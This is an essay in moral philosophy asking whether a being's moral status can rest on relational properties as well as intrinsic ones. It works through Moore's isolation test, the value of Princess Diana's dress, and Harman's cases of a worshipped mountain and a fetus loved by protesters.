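# Intrinsic and relational grounds of moral considerability

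## Two questions: on whose behalf a being counts, and what makes it count

A being is morally considerable if it counts for its own sake, and not only because what happens to it matters to someone else. Philosophers also say that such a being has moral standing or moral status, and they mostly use the three terms interchangeably. Almost everyone ascribes moral status to adult humans, many people ascribe it to dogs, and hardly anyone ascribes it to a fingernail, which its owner may clip without having to justify it. Disputes over abortion, animal experiments, the care of people with severe cognitive impairments and the protection of ecosystems all depend in part on which beings have moral status.

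Two questions underlie these disputes, and people easily confuse them. The first is on whose behalf a being counts, its own or somebody else's. The second is what fact about the being or its situation makes it count. That fact is the *ground* of the being's moral status. A philosopher may hold that a newborn counts entirely on its own behalf, and that it does so because it is somebody's child. This combination sounds wrong to many readers, who quickly infer that if the parents are part of the explanation, the child must count for the parents' sake. A good deal depends on whether that inference is valid.

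### What moral status is

In her book *Moral Status* (1997), the American philosopher Mary Anne Warren defines an entity as having moral status if moral agents have or can have obligations toward it (quoted in Lovering 2004, *Mary Anne Warren on “Full” Moral Status*). Moral agents may not treat such an entity just as they please, and must give weight to its needs, interests or well-being when they decide what to do. They must do this not merely because it benefits people, but because the entity's needs have "moral importance in their own right".

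The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* defines moral status more abstractly. A being has moral status if it matters morally, even a little, in its own right, which means there are moral reasons, for its sake, to treat it in some ways and not others. These reasons need not concern welfare and can include reasons to respect a being's autonomy. The philosopher David DeGrazia has a stricter definition, which Clarke and Savulescu (2021) discuss in *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status*. Under this definition, X has moral status when moral agents have obligations regarding X, X has interests, and the obligations rest at least partly on those interests. The choice of definition matters in borderline cases. If moral status requires interests, a mountain without interests cannot have it, however people feel about the mountain.

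Even if everything we say about moral status could be said in terms of obligations and interests, there are reasons to keep the term. Clarke and Savulescu report DeGrazia's own reason, that it is a handy abbreviation, and add a better one, that it connects a being's moral properties with its non-moral ones. To say that a creature has moral status is to say that agents have obligations to it because it can feel, or reason, or has whatever other property the right account identifies. Explaining why the term is useful therefore already involves the question of what grounds those obligations.

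Many writers add that agents *owe* a being with moral status decent treatment, and *wrong* it when they fall short. Suppose a man beats his dog. A utilitarian, who judges acts by the total welfare they produce, includes the dog's pain in that total and condemns the beating because a better outcome was available. On the non-utilitarian view, the man has reasons to spare the dog that come before any such total and may conflict with it. If he ignores them without justification, he wrongs the dog, besides acting wrongly. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry included the possibility of being wronged in its definition of moral status. The current version treats it as essential only to non-utilitarian accounts, though it allows that a utilitarian could say that agents owe it to animals to count their interests properly. So one can accept that animals have moral status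 without accepting that anyone can wrong them, but the idea of wronging makes it much easier to see what "for its own sake" excludes. For example, someone who scratches a neighbour's car wrongs the neighbour but not the car.

Immanuel Kant's remarks on cruelty to animals are the classic contrasting case. Kant thought that only rational beings have moral status, so animals have none, but that there were still reasons not to be cruel to them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral status, he held that a person who is cruel to animals may develop habits of mind that lead to cruelty toward people. A duty like this, which concerns animals but is owed to human beings, is usually called an indirect duty. If a man's cruelty to his dog never affected how he treated people, the reason based on habits would disappear, although the beatings would hurt the dog just as much.

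Some arguments about infants have the same form. Warren once pointed out that a practice of infanticide would deprive would-be parents of children to adopt. That may be an excellent reason against the practice, but it is a reason for the sake of the would-be parents.

The line is not always easy to draw, and Warren herself may have crossed it. Lovering notes her suggestion that people who want humanity to flourish into the distant future would be wise to accord moral status to plant and animal species. He objects that this contradicts her own definition. She had said that a being with moral status counts for more than its benefits to others, yet her whole case for according species that status is that doing so benefits others. One could reply that humanity might have a selfish reason to start caring about species for their own sake, just as a lonely man may have a selfish reason to make friends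 but, once he has them, not value them as a remedy for loneliness. But this explains only why people would do well to adopt the attitude, so Lovering can still object that it gives no reason to think species merit it. A related dispute arises for some contractualists, who derive morality from terms that people could reasonably agree on. They argue that a parent may reject any agreement that leaves her severely impaired child unprotected, and their critics question whether such protection is for the child's sake or the parent's.

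Many non-utilitarian writers also allow that moral status comes in degrees. They call the highest degree *full moral status*, which people ordinarily ascribe to all persons equally. Its core is a very strong presumption against killing the being, experimenting on it or making it suffer, even to save several others. Some writers add strong reasons to aid the being and to treat it fairly. For example, a parent has to divide food fairly between two hungry children, but a farmer need not divide feed fairly among his chickens.

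### The duplicate test

Grounds fall into two classes, depending on whether the property involved is intrinsic or relational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) sets out a test proposed by the philosopher David Lewis. A thing shares its *intrinsic* properties with every perfect duplicate of itself, whatever the duplicate's surroundings. An extrinsic or *relational* property depends on how the thing relates to something outside itself, so a duplicate placed elsewhere may lack it.

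Mass and weight are the stock example of the difference between intrinsic and relational properties. An exact copy of a brick on Earth would have the same mass on the Moon but weigh much less, because weight depends on the pull of whatever body the brick is resting on. In *Rethinking “Rethinking the Moral Status Debate”*, Crummett (2022) gives the everyday example of having a cat sitting in his lap, a property he loses if the cat walks off, even though he himself hasn't changed. A more serious example is Xanthippe, who became a widow when her husband Socrates died, wherever she was at the time. Philosophers call this a "mere Cambridge change", a change in what is true of someone that need not alter the person.

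A property that depends only on relations among a thing's own parts counts as intrinsic here. Most people have legs longer than their arms, which is a relation between limbs, but an exact duplicate of such a person would have it too. For this reason some metaphysicians dislike "relational" as the opposite of "intrinsic", though writers on value routinely use it that way. A property can also be extrinsic because it depends on what is absent from a thing's surroundings. Being more than a mile from any rhododendron is an extrinsic property of a stone, since an exact duplicate of the stone could be lying under one. Being untouched, being rare and being alone are also extrinsic.

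Applied to moral status, the test gives fairly clear results. On the usual assumptions about brains and minds, the capacity to feel pain is intrinsic, because if a dog has it, a perfect duplicate of the dog has it too. Being somebody's child is relational, because a perfect duplicate of a newborn, formed by a chemical accident, would have no parents.

The two questions now cross to give four combinations.

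| | What makes it count is intrinsic | What makes it count is a relation |
|---|---|---|
| **It counts for its own sake** | A dog in pain: its suffering matters on the dog's account, because it can feel | Disputed: an infant that has moral status because it is someone's child |
| **It counts for another's sake** | A sharp knife: it matters to the cook, because of its edge | A neighbour's car: it matters on the neighbour's account, because she owns it |

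The knife's sharpness is intrinsic, but its usefulness depends on there being something to cut and someone who wants it cut, so a purist could move the knife one cell to the right. The table places it by the feature a person would cite to explain why they would keep this knife rather than another. People disagree about the top right-hand cell, including whether anything can belong there. Hardly anyone disputes the other two entries.

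### One word for both questions

That cell looks empty partly because philosophers have used "intrinsic" for both the top row and the left-hand column. The English philosopher G. E. Moore did much to establish the habit. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), he proposed finding out which things have intrinsic value by asking of each whether its existence would still be good "in absolute isolation". Dussault (2014), in *Fitting-Attitude Analyses and the Relation Between Final and Intrinsic Value*, sets out the test's assumptions. A thing in isolation keeps its intrinsic properties and loses its relations to other things. Moore uses the test to separate what is good as an end from what is good merely as a means. He says that once everything a mere means might lead to is taken away, its "intrinsic worthlessness becomes apparent". So whatever is good as an end must be good because of its intrinsic properties,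 the ones it would keep in isolation.

The last step does not follow, because isolation removes every relational ground as well as a thing's usefulness. Something that passes the test has value that does not depend on its surroundings, but a failure has two possible explanations. The thing may have been a mere means, or it may have been good for its own sake because of a relation that the experimenter has removed. The difference matters for an infant considered without parents, family or any other human being, and the test cannot determine which explanation is correct.

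In *The Conception of Intrinsic Value* (1922), Moore held that a thing's intrinsic value depends solely on its intrinsic properties. He also observed that people who insist that goodness is "objective" usually want to defend the further claim that it is intrinsic. These claims are separate, because a fact can be both objective and relational, such as the fact that one person is another's daughter. Anyone who rejects relational grounds because they would make moral status a matter of opinion is confusing the two claims, though some relational grounds, such as being loved or admired, do depend on people's attitudes.

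In 1983 the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard separated the two questions in an article whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) summarises. She argued that the opposite of instrumental value is *final* value, the value a thing has as an end or for its own sake. The opposite of intrinsic value is extrinsic value, and that contrast concerns where the value comes from. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen similarly define intrinsic value as value that rests on a thing's internal properties, and final value as the value a thing has for its own sake. With the terms separated, it is at least intelligible that something could have final value because of its relations.

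The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on value still uses "intrinsic value" for what Korsgaard calls final value, out of respect for tradition, but warns that this usage settles nothing about grounds. Definitions of moral standing often omit that warning. They use the phrase "for intrinsic reasons" to describe how a being's interests are taken into account, and gloss it as "for their own sake". This gloss is harmless as long as nobody infers from it that the grounds must be intrinsic too.

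The ambiguity causes a difficulty in Owe, Baum and Coeckelbergh (2022). *Nonhuman Value* defines the intrinsically valuable as what is valuable for its own sake, and then considers theories that take their values from whatever people happen to value. Suppose one citizen values ecosystems for their own sake and another values handkerchiefs for theirs. The three writers find it reasonable to say that ecosystems and handkerchiefs have intrinsic value on such a theory, and also reasonable to deny it. The answer depends on whether one attends to how the citizens value these things or to the fact that their value comes from the citizens.

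### Moral individualism

Moral individualism is the view that only a being's intrinsic properties can ground its moral status, but it leaves open which ones do. The most familiar candidate is sentience, the capacity for pleasure and pain. Others are self-awareness, the capacity to care about things, and autonomy, which Kant made the basis of human dignity. Crummett thinks most people take moral status to depend on intrinsic properties of this sort. He offers no survey, but the leading theories of full moral status mostly appeal to capacities an individual has on its own.

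The intrinsic view is attractive because moral status seems to be something a being takes with it wherever it goes, like its mass. Crummett criticizes an essay by Ben Rossi, who argues that full moral status depends on the morally good and bad consequences of a general rule that beings of a certain class have it. Writing for the Prindle Post, an ethics website, Crummett imagines hostile aliens who will destroy the world unless everyone stops treating the site's writers as having full moral status. On Rossi's account, it seems, the writers would lose that status even though they themselves had not changed. Cheap artificial wombs would strengthen embryos' claim to moral status simply by making embryos less of a burden to protect, again without any change in the embryos. Rossi concedes that this is odd. Crummett adds that the account is circular, because nobody can work out how good or bad a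 rule's consequences are without already knowing which of the beings it affects have moral status.

The example is effective against Rossi but less effective against relational grounds in general, because outsiders can disturb some relations more easily than others. A threat from space, for instance, cannot change the fact that a woman is her mother's daughter.

A political objection may be stronger than the one about aliens. Lovering argues that if Warren may grant moral status because doing so helps humanity flourish, a racist may grant it to white people alone because doing so helps white people flourish. He considers a revision in which intrinsic grounds always take priority, so that a group's advantage could never override the status that all normal adults have as moral agents. Relational considerations could then add beings to the moral community but never remove anyone who belonged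 there on intrinsic grounds. Individualists will reply that it is safer to do without relational grounds altogether. But as Clarke and Savulescu recount, defenders of slavery usually appealed to intrinsic properties, in the form of supposed natural differences between kinds of human beings. Aristotle, for example, claimed that some people lacked the capacity for deliberation and foresight. Individualism gave no protection against such claims until people were willing to look at the facts.

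Philosophers normally take moral status to give *agent-neutral* reasons, which hold for every moral agent and not only for those with a special tie to the being. A father has two reasons not to kill his daughter. One comes from being her parent and applies only to her parents. The other comes from her moral status and applies equally to a stranger or, in the encyclopedia's example, to an intelligent Martian. It may be worse for the father to kill her than for the stranger to do so, but that does not give her a higher status than other children. An intrinsic ground easily explains the Martian's reason, since the relevant property is in the child herself. The American philosopher Jeff McMahan has objected that special relationships give reasons only to those in them.

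Some relational facts do give everyone reasons, though. If a car belongs to a woman, even strangers have a reason not to scratch it. This example shows that a reason can rest on a relation and still apply to people outside it. It does not show that a relation can ground moral status, because the reason is for the owner's sake rather than the car's.

The first cases that test individualism are a dress that seems valuable for its own sake because Princess Diana owned it, a mountain that matters enormously to those who worship it, and a fetus that matters enormously to those who love it. Two more compare an infant with a dog of equal mental capacity, and a dependent animal with its exact duplicate in the wild. The last two are a person nobody relates to at all and a robot whose owners treat it as one of the family.

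## Princess Diana's dress: value for its own sake that rests on a relation

Suppose a museum owns a dress that belonged to Diana, Princess of Wales, and a workshop sews a copy so exact that no expert could tell the two apart. Most visitors who came for the original will not care about the copy. If they are right to distinguish between them, the value of the dress is not intrinsic, because the copy has every intrinsic property of the original and lacks the value. The visitors do not seem to want the original as a mere means either, since nobody is going to wear it and the copy would work equally well as clothing.

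Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, use Princess Diana's dress to argue that some things have final value, or value for their own sake, without having intrinsic value. They mention it alongside Napoleon's hat and a gun from the battle of Verdun. They reject Moore's view that final value must rest on intrinsic properties. They do not dispute the converse claim, that whatever is intrinsically valuable is valuable for its own sake, which hardly anyone had questioned at the time.

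### Who confers the value, and what it rests on

Korsgaard had reached the same conclusion by a different route, which Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think fails. Her 1983 article, *Two distinctions in goodness*, allows that people can value something as an end although its value comes from outside it. This happens when a thing is good as an end because somebody takes an interest in it for its own sake. For example, a woman might collect pressed ferns with no further purpose. On the view Korsgaard draws from Kant, the woman's rational choice makes the collection good. Its goodness comes from her and not from the ferns, so Korsgaard counts it as extrinsic.

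Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that talk of where a value comes from is ambiguous. It may refer to the value's *supervenience base*, the features of a thing that make it valuable, or to its *constitutive ground*, whatever makes those features count as valuable. They use chess as an analogy. Whether a bishop may move to a certain square depends on the move and on where the pieces stand, but bishops move diagonally only because people have adopted the rules of chess. The position is the supervenience base of the move's legality, and the conventions are its constitutive ground.

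Suppose, as some philosophers do, that things are valuable only because people prefer them. Anna admires a blue dress for its cut and colour, and Beth admires the same dress because Diana owned it. A preference confers the value in both cases, so the constitutive ground of that value lies outside the dress. But Beth values the dress for its relation to Diana, while Anna values it for properties it has in itself and would be just as happy with a perfect copy. The dress therefore has intrinsic value for Anna, even though her preference confers that value.

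A person's reasons usually reveal the supervenience base. If someone asks Beth why the museum should keep the dress out of the sun, she will say that Diana wore it. At least if she is acting for the sake of the dress, she will not cite her desire for it to last, even though that desire moves her to act.

A thing can also have its value in situations where the constitutive ground of that value is absent. *The Varieties of Intrinsic Value* (O'Neill 1992) illustrates this with emotivism, the theory that moral utterances express attitudes and state no facts. An emotivist can consistently cheer for rain forests existing after humans are extinct. She has her attitude now, but its object is a forest in a world with nobody left to have attitudes. So even if all value comes from human attitudes, it does not follow that only human beings matter, or that the last man on Earth may burn down the forests.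 Chess is different, as Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen admit, because a move that our rules permit would be illegal if people had adopted other rules.

The philosopher Michael Zimmerman objected that this does not keep preferences out of the base. If people in our world prefer a forest, then in every possible world the forest has the property of being preferred by people in *our* world, and its value might rest on that property. But nobody who protects a forest for its own sake gives that property as the reason.

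If the distinction holds, Korsgaard's argument shows only that the constitutive ground of a thing's final value may lie outside the thing. A follower of Moore could accept this and still hold that every final value rests on the intrinsic properties of the thing that has it.

### Pens, stamps and wild valleys

Refuting Moore's view requires a case in which the relation is part of the supervenience base. Shelly Kagan suggested uniqueness, which depends on what else exists. In *Rethinking intrinsic value*, Kagan (1998) went further and argued that a thing's value for its own sake may depend partly on its usefulness. His best-known example is the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation. That use is long past, but Kagan suggests that because of it "the world is richer for the existence of the pen". Korsgaard gives the similar example of a mink coat. People who want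 one would not swap it for a plastic parka that kept them warmer, yet nobody would care about coats if human beings did not feel the cold.

O'Neill uses cases from nature conservation to answer an argument that rarity has no place in an environmental ethic. According to the argument, to hold an environmental ethic is to hold that natural things have intrinsic value, but rarity is a relational property, so the value a thing has because it is rare cannot be intrinsic. O'Neill replies that the argument uses "intrinsic" in two senses. The word means "not merely instrumental" in the definition of an environmental ethic and "resting on non-relational properties" in the claim about rarity. If it keeps one meaning throughout, the conclusion does not follow, and conservationists can go on caring about the rarity of orchids.

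He adds that even when a thing's value depends on its relation to human beings, that value need not consist in its usefulness to them. His example is untouched wilderness, which has its value because we are absent from it. The naturalist John Muir opposed damming the Hetch Hetchy valley in California, arguing that wild mountain parks should bear no marks of human work.

The American philosopher Monroe Beardsley came close to this conclusion in 1965. He thought a rare stamp is valuable because it is rare, and not for the sake of anything else. But he declined to call it valuable for its own sake, because the Post Office could take the value away without altering the stamp, by printing a few hundred million more. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen answer that this assumes the point in dispute. The possibility of reprinting shows that the stamp's value rests on a relation, but it shows that the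 stamp lacks value for its own sake only if such value must rest on intrinsic properties. They do allow that some values may be neither for a thing's own sake nor for the sake of something else, which makes it harder to show that the dress is valuable for its own sake.

Zimmerman asked why rarity should make a stamp valuable for its own sake. A stamp's usefulness for sending letters is also a relational property that makes it valuable, but nobody thinks it makes the stamp valuable for its own sake. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen call this a fair worry and do not try to settle it. They note that the same question arises about intrinsic properties, since only some of those give a thing final value. A knife's sharpness, for instance, normally does not.

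### A means of contact with Diana

One objection is that people who admire Diana want some connection with her and value the dress as a means to it. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that this wish may be why people came to value the dress, even if they now value it for its own sake. They compare the dress to wilderness, which many people want to stay wild even if they can never go there.

The same check works for the dress. An admirer in Peru who will never see it may still be sorry to hear that moths have eaten it, even though she has lost no contact she was going to have. The objection loses its force if merely thinking about the dress counts as connecting her with Diana, because "connection" then means little more than caring about the dress.

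A more difficult possibility is that people value the dress neither as a means nor for its own sake. In *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, Langton (2007) imagines a man called Rudolph who values his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage. The ring may have useful effects, such as making him uneasy if he notices it while flirting, but he values it because of its association with something else he values, not for those effects. Beth may value the dress for Diana's sake in the same way. If so, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen can show that the dress is not a means without showing that it has final value.

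A blog post about the philosopher Miles Tucker's paper, *Final Value and Fitting Attitudes* (2016), describes the view that final value need not be intrinsic as "now widely accepted". Tucker argues in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat* that this acceptance rests on bad examples. On one standard account, a thing has final value only if it does not owe its value to the value of something else. The dress owes its value to the value of Diana's life and actions, and would have had a different value if she had been a villain. The pen also lacks final value on this account, because it is valuable for having been useful, and it was useful only because what it helped to bring about was good.

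Tucker argues that it makes no difference to define final value by what it is fitting to care about for its own sake. It is fitting to care about the dress, he says, only because it is fitting to care about Diana. He concludes that the dress, the pen and the coat have sentimental value, which is value *for* particular people, whose feelings these things can arouse. He takes final value, by contrast, to be impartial.

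The argument is less convincing for the Verdun gun, since the battle's importance hardly depends on anything good about it. It also relies on the principle that one thing's being worth caring about cannot make another thing worth caring about for its own sake. There seem to be exceptions. A man may come to love his wife's daughter because he loves his wife, and in time love the girl for her own sake. Tucker could answer that the girl was worth loving anyway and the man merely met her through the marriage, whereas without Diana the dress would be an ordinary dress. That seems right about the dress, which may well make the most famous example a poor one.

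But Tucker concedes that the argument may not apply to O'Neill's untouched forest. The forest's value depends on the absence of people, and the forest does not obviously derive that value from some other valuable thing. Tucker is confident that such cases can be handled another way but does not attempt it. One genuine case is enough to show that final value need not be intrinsic.

### Moving the value from the dress to a fact

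Some philosophers accept the common judgments about these examples but assign the value to something else. Zimmerman and Ben Bradley are among the many who hold that only states of affairs, or facts, are ultimately valuable. On this view, the real bearer of value is the state of affairs that Diana's dress exists. That state of affairs includes Diana and her having owned the dress, although she is not part of the dress itself. The value therefore rests on internal features of its bearer, as Moore required, and the same treatment works for the pen, the stamp and the wilderness. Kagan thinks such a reduction might well succeed. In a closing footnote, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen say that if it did, there would be little point in arguing for non-intrinsic final values.

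Their main reply is that the proposal gets the explanation backwards. If it is good that the wilderness exists, that is because the wilderness is valuable, so the state of affairs gets its value from the thing. They also doubt that the existence of a valuable thing is always valuable. Someone may think it would be wrong to destroy Diana's dress without thinking the world is better for containing it. It is also unclear which state of affairs is supposed to have the value. It might be that the dress exists, or that it continues to exist now that it is here. Or perhaps its existence isn't good at all, and only its deliberate destruction would be bad.

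The Swedish philosopher Ingmar Persson suggested a different candidate, the state of affairs that the dress *belonged to Diana*. This avoids the objection that the explanation runs backwards, because the value of the dress does not obviously explain why it would be good that Diana owned it. But the proposal implies that anyone who treasures the dress thinks it was good that Diana owned it, which is an odd opinion that they need not hold.

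The reduction is attractive partly because it is convenient. Logicians have a detailed theory of sentences beginning "it is good that", and values are easier to add up if they belong to one kind of thing. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen take an argument from the nature of value more seriously. According to *fitting-attitude* theories, to be valuable is to be something it is fitting to favour. If favouring means preferring, its objects seem to be states of affairs, because someone who prefers an apple to an orange really prefers having or eating the apple. The same seems to follow if favouring means promoting, since a curator can promote the survival of a dress but not the dress itself.

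However, people also love, admire, respect, cherish and protect, and they can direct these attitudes at things and persons. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen follow Marcia Baron in holding that different values call for different responses. They quote Elizabeth Anderson's example of a woman who loves a gravely ill man and may best express her love by wishing that he die quickly. Her love is for *him*, and it cannot consist in a preference for his continued existence.

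Zimmerman later replied that people might treasure the dress itself but do so for the sake of the fact that it belonged to Diana. This reply depends on reading "for the sake of" very strictly. If valuing a thing because of some feature always means valuing it for the sake of that feature, then nobody who can say why she values something values it for its own sake. That consequence is a strong reason not to defend Moore's principle this way. Reducing the dress's value to the value of a fact would also be little help to a moral individualist, because moral status belongs to beings, and nobody can owe anything to a fact.

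### Essential properties instead of intrinsic ones

Kagan also asked why anyone should care whether a value rests on intrinsic properties. Parsons (2016), in *Intrinsic value and intrinsic properties*, answers with the example of Choco, a piece of chocolate. Suppose a thing is valuable if it has *any* property such that it is good for there to be things with that property. It is good that there are things made of chocolate. But things made of chocolate exist exactly when things with the property of being *such that something is made of chocolate* exist, so it must be good that there are things with that property too. If anything is made of chocolate, everything has that property, including a piece of carob. So if Choco is valuable, the carob and everything else are valuable too.

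Parsons concludes that when people call one thing valuable and another not, they usually mean that it is valuable because of its intrinsic properties. The chocolate can be valuable in this way and still be a mere means to pleasure, so he rejects the claim, which Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen did not challenge, that whatever is valuable because of its intrinsic properties is valuable for its own sake. He does not rule out relational final value, and suggests that biodiversity and great works of art might be examples. But his argument gives defenders of relational grounds a reason for caution, because not every relational property can count. Every kettle in England, for example, has the property of existing in a world where Diana once owned a dress.

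Fitting-attitude theories suggest a different restriction from the one Moore wanted. A thing's *essential* properties are those it could not exist without. Intrinsic properties need not be essential, since a ship could have been a different colour. Moore sometimes seems to require that intrinsic value depend on essential properties, as when he says that the same thing cannot have intrinsic value at one time and lack it at another.

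The case for the restriction is that when people value something only for a feature it might easily have lacked, they hardly seem to value the thing itself. A suitor who cares for an heiress because of her fortune does not really care for *her*. But if he loves her for a kindness that runs deep in her character, the kindness is his reason for loving her, and she is still the one he loves.

Some essential properties are relational. A signature is essentially the work of the person whose signature it is, and an identical mark by anyone else is a forgery. So a final value that rests on essential properties may still rest on a relation. But the dress's connection to Diana is not essential to it, because it would have been the same dress if she had left it in the shop. A fitting-attitude theorist can reply that people treasure it for its own sake as a relic of Diana, though not as a dress, since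 nothing unconnected with her could be her relic. This defends the example too easily, because the suitor might likewise claim to love the heiress for her own sake *as an heiress*, since she could not be one without an inheritance. Restricting final value to essential properties rules out very little until someone explains which descriptions count. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think that essential value may be more interesting than intrinsic value, but they doubt that most of what people care about has it.

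They call the inference from "valuable for its own sake" to "valuable in itself" "quick but invalid". Tucker may be right about the dress, but the wilderness example alone casts serious doubt on the inference. A moral individualist therefore cannot refute a relational view just by pointing out that a being counts for its own sake. The individualist needs a separate reason to think that the being's relations cannot be what makes it count.

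The dress still does not have moral status. If an attendant burns it, he wrongs the museum and may distress Diana's admirers, but he does not wrong the dress. Another blog post, *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009), observes that people may value a memento non-instrumentally, and treats whether a thing is one "on whose behalf the reason exerts its normative force" as a further question.

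## A worshipped mountain and a loved fetus: whether love or worship can confer status

People who worship a mountain may think that it has a well-being of its own and that they owe it something, while visitors who treasure Princess Diana's dress think neither of these things about the dress. In *Sacred mountains and beloved fetuses* (2006), the Princeton philosopher Elizabeth Harman says that people *attribute* moral status to whatever they love, worship or feel deep concern for, because these attitudes seem appropriate only toward things that have moral status. She asks whether attributing moral status to a thing can also give it that status.

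Elsewhere she sometimes defined moral status so that only intrinsic properties could matter to it. She drops that definition here because being worshipped is a relational property, and the definition would rule it out without argument.

In her first case, a tribe worships Mountain X. Its members believe the mountain matters in its own right, that it protects them, and that any hiking on it harms it and is a great tragedy. Several nearby mountains are also suitable for hiking, though X is slightly more enjoyable. A group of hikers knows all this and decides to hike X anyway. Harman takes it as clear that the tribe's worship gives the hikers some reason to stay off, even if the tribe will never find out that they went. Someone might object that the tribe is wrong about the mountain, and that other people's mistakes give nobody a reason to do anything. Harman does not argue against this at length,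 but points out that the tribe's mistake is what makes the case puzzling. The hikers do not seem free to ignore the worship just because they don't share the beliefs.

One explanation is that the worship has given Mountain X moral status. Under the general principle, which Harman calls *Attributions Endow*, a thing gains moral status if some people worship it or care deeply about its well-being.

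### The transitivity of respect

The best case for the principle comes from Mary Anne Warren. She allows that people may be able to protect sacred objects and places without owing anything to them. But she thinks it is difficult to respect people without respecting, to some degree, the things they accord strong moral status. "Respect is, in this sense, transitive", she writes, meaning that it passes from a person to what that person reveres. Suppose a hiker tells the tribe that their mountain is just a heap of rock, but that he will keep off it because he would hate to upset them. He has protected the mountain, but he has treated their religion only as something that makes them easy to upset. Harman gives the example of a non-believer who knocks a Jewish sacred text onto the floor and kisses it before putting it back on the shelf, as a believer would.

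Warren's principle is weaker than Attributions Endow in two ways. She claims only that respect carries over in some cases, and she says that we should *accord* status to what others revere, not that it thereby has status. Harman thinks Warren is best read as meaning that these things do gain status, since otherwise she would be advising people to deceive themselves. A third possibility is that the person who kisses the book is respecting it as a way of respecting the believers, and the book matters for their sake. Similarly, a visitor can stand for another country's anthem without holding any view about what the anthem is owed.

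The principle also becomes dangerous if respecting a judgment means partly accepting it. Warren says it implies that the two sides of the abortion debate should respect each other's judgments about the moral status of women as well as fetuses. By the same reasoning, people would have to partly accept a racist's low opinion of others. Harman supplies a reply that lets defenders of Attributions Endow avoid this result. Having moral status means meeting at least one of several conditions. Being cared about might be one of them, but someone who is despised could still meet the others.

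### Strangers who love a fetus

In Harman's second case, Nina has become pregnant despite using two forms of contraception, and she plans an abortion. Outside the only clinic in town, protesters guess why she has come and shout that they love her baby even if she doesn't. They sincerely love this particular fetus. They will mourn its death and describe Nina to others so that more people can pray for its soul. If caring deeply about a thing is enough to give it moral status, the protesters have given Nina's fetus that status.

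Many people would find that intolerable, and even opponents of abortion do not argue this way. They think a fetus matters because it is human or could become a person, and would matter just as much if nobody loved it. But a defender of Attributions Endow could say that love confers status only on things that otherwise lack it, or that it adds too little to a fetus's existing status for anyone to mention. Harman therefore revises the principle to *Attributions Endow-II*, which applies only to things that otherwise lack moral status, and argues against it as follows.

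1. Fetuses that are not yet conscious lack moral status.
2. If Attributions Endow-II is true, many such fetuses have moral status, because protesters love them.
3. So Attributions Endow-II is false.

The second premise is hard to deny, because the protesters' love is sincere and intense. Harman acknowledges that the first premise is an assumption. It differs slightly from her own view, which is that a fetus that will later become conscious already has moral status. This difference doesn't affect Nina's fetus, which will die before it is conscious. More importantly, a reader who thinks every fetus has moral status from conception has no reason to accept the first premise, and so no reason yet to give up Attributions Endow-II.

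Harman also addresses readers who hold a middle position, on which early fetuses have a little moral status and their deaths are not very serious. The protesters think Nina's fetus has the status of a child, and they love it about as much as anyone can love something that cannot respond. So if attributions confer status at all, this fetus should receive as much as they can confer. Abortion also deprives it of an entire life as a person, which is an enormous loss. Someone could reply that attributions never confer more than a low status, and that a low status makes even enormous losses count for little. Harman rejects the second claim because she thinks equal harms to beings with moral status matter equally. But many philosophers accept degrees of moral status, and they can hold the middle position without much difficulty.

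### Looking for a principled line

The obvious response is that only some attributions confer status, and that the tribe's does while the protesters' does not. Harman's reply has three premises. If any attribution confers status on something that otherwise lacks it, the tribe's does. If any attribution fails to confer status, the protesters' fails. The tribe's cannot succeed while the protesters' fails. So either all attributions confer status or none do, and her earlier argument rules out that all do.

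The argument depends on the third premise. Harman points out that the protesters feel as strongly as the tribe, and that some of them make their protests the centre of their lives. The two cases do differ in what other people would lose, since the hikers would lose a slightly better hike and Nina would lose control over her body. Harman thinks this difference might explain why Nina's reasons outweigh any reasons that come from the fetus's moral status, but not why the fetus has no moral status. In the same way, a drowning child matters no less when a rescue would be dangerous.

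But other people's interests sometimes prevent an obligation from arising at all. If a man sincerely promises a friend his neighbour's car, the neighbour has no obligation to hand it over, not even one outweighed by her own need for it, because the car was never the man's to give. A defender of conferral could say that the power to confer moral status is limited in the same way and does not extend to what is inside another person's body. Warren sets limits of this kind in a passage quoted in *The Ever Conscious View* (Lovering, 2011), where she says that people may reject attributions of moral status that are irrational, cruel or incompatible with the moral rights of others.

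So the third premise is less secure than Harman suggests. But her opponents face a difficulty, because love and worship do not seem to be exercises of a power to confer status. People make promises in order to create obligations, whereas the tribe and the protesters both think they are recognising a status that already existed. If they are mistaken, it is unclear why their mistake should confer that status.

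In a footnote, Harman mentions a further problem with the mountain example. Even if worship gave Mountain X moral status, the hikers would have to consider only its needs and well-being, and hiking does not ordinarily harm a mountain. The worship would also have to make hiking harmful to it. Nina's fetus is the better candidate for conferred status in this respect, because it has a future to lose.

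### A loss the tribe never learns of

Harman explains the hikers' reason not to hike on X without giving the mountain moral status. She argues that hiking there is bad for the members of the tribe, who uncontroversially have moral status, even if they never hear of it. She compares them to a woman who wrongly believes her husband is faithful. His long affair makes her life worse even if she never finds out and it never affects how her life feels to her. A common explanation is that how well someone's life goes depends partly on whether she gets what she wants, and this woman wanted a faithful husband. The members of the tribe likewise deeply want nobody to hike on X.

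The protesters deeply want Nina not to have an abortion, so the explanation seems to make her abortion bad for them. Harman denies that it is, because some desires have no bearing on a person's well-being. For example, Sally is fascinated by Mark, a young man who works in her local video store. She will never approach him, but she wants him never to have a lover. If Mark is happily in love and Sally does not know, nothing bad has happened to her.

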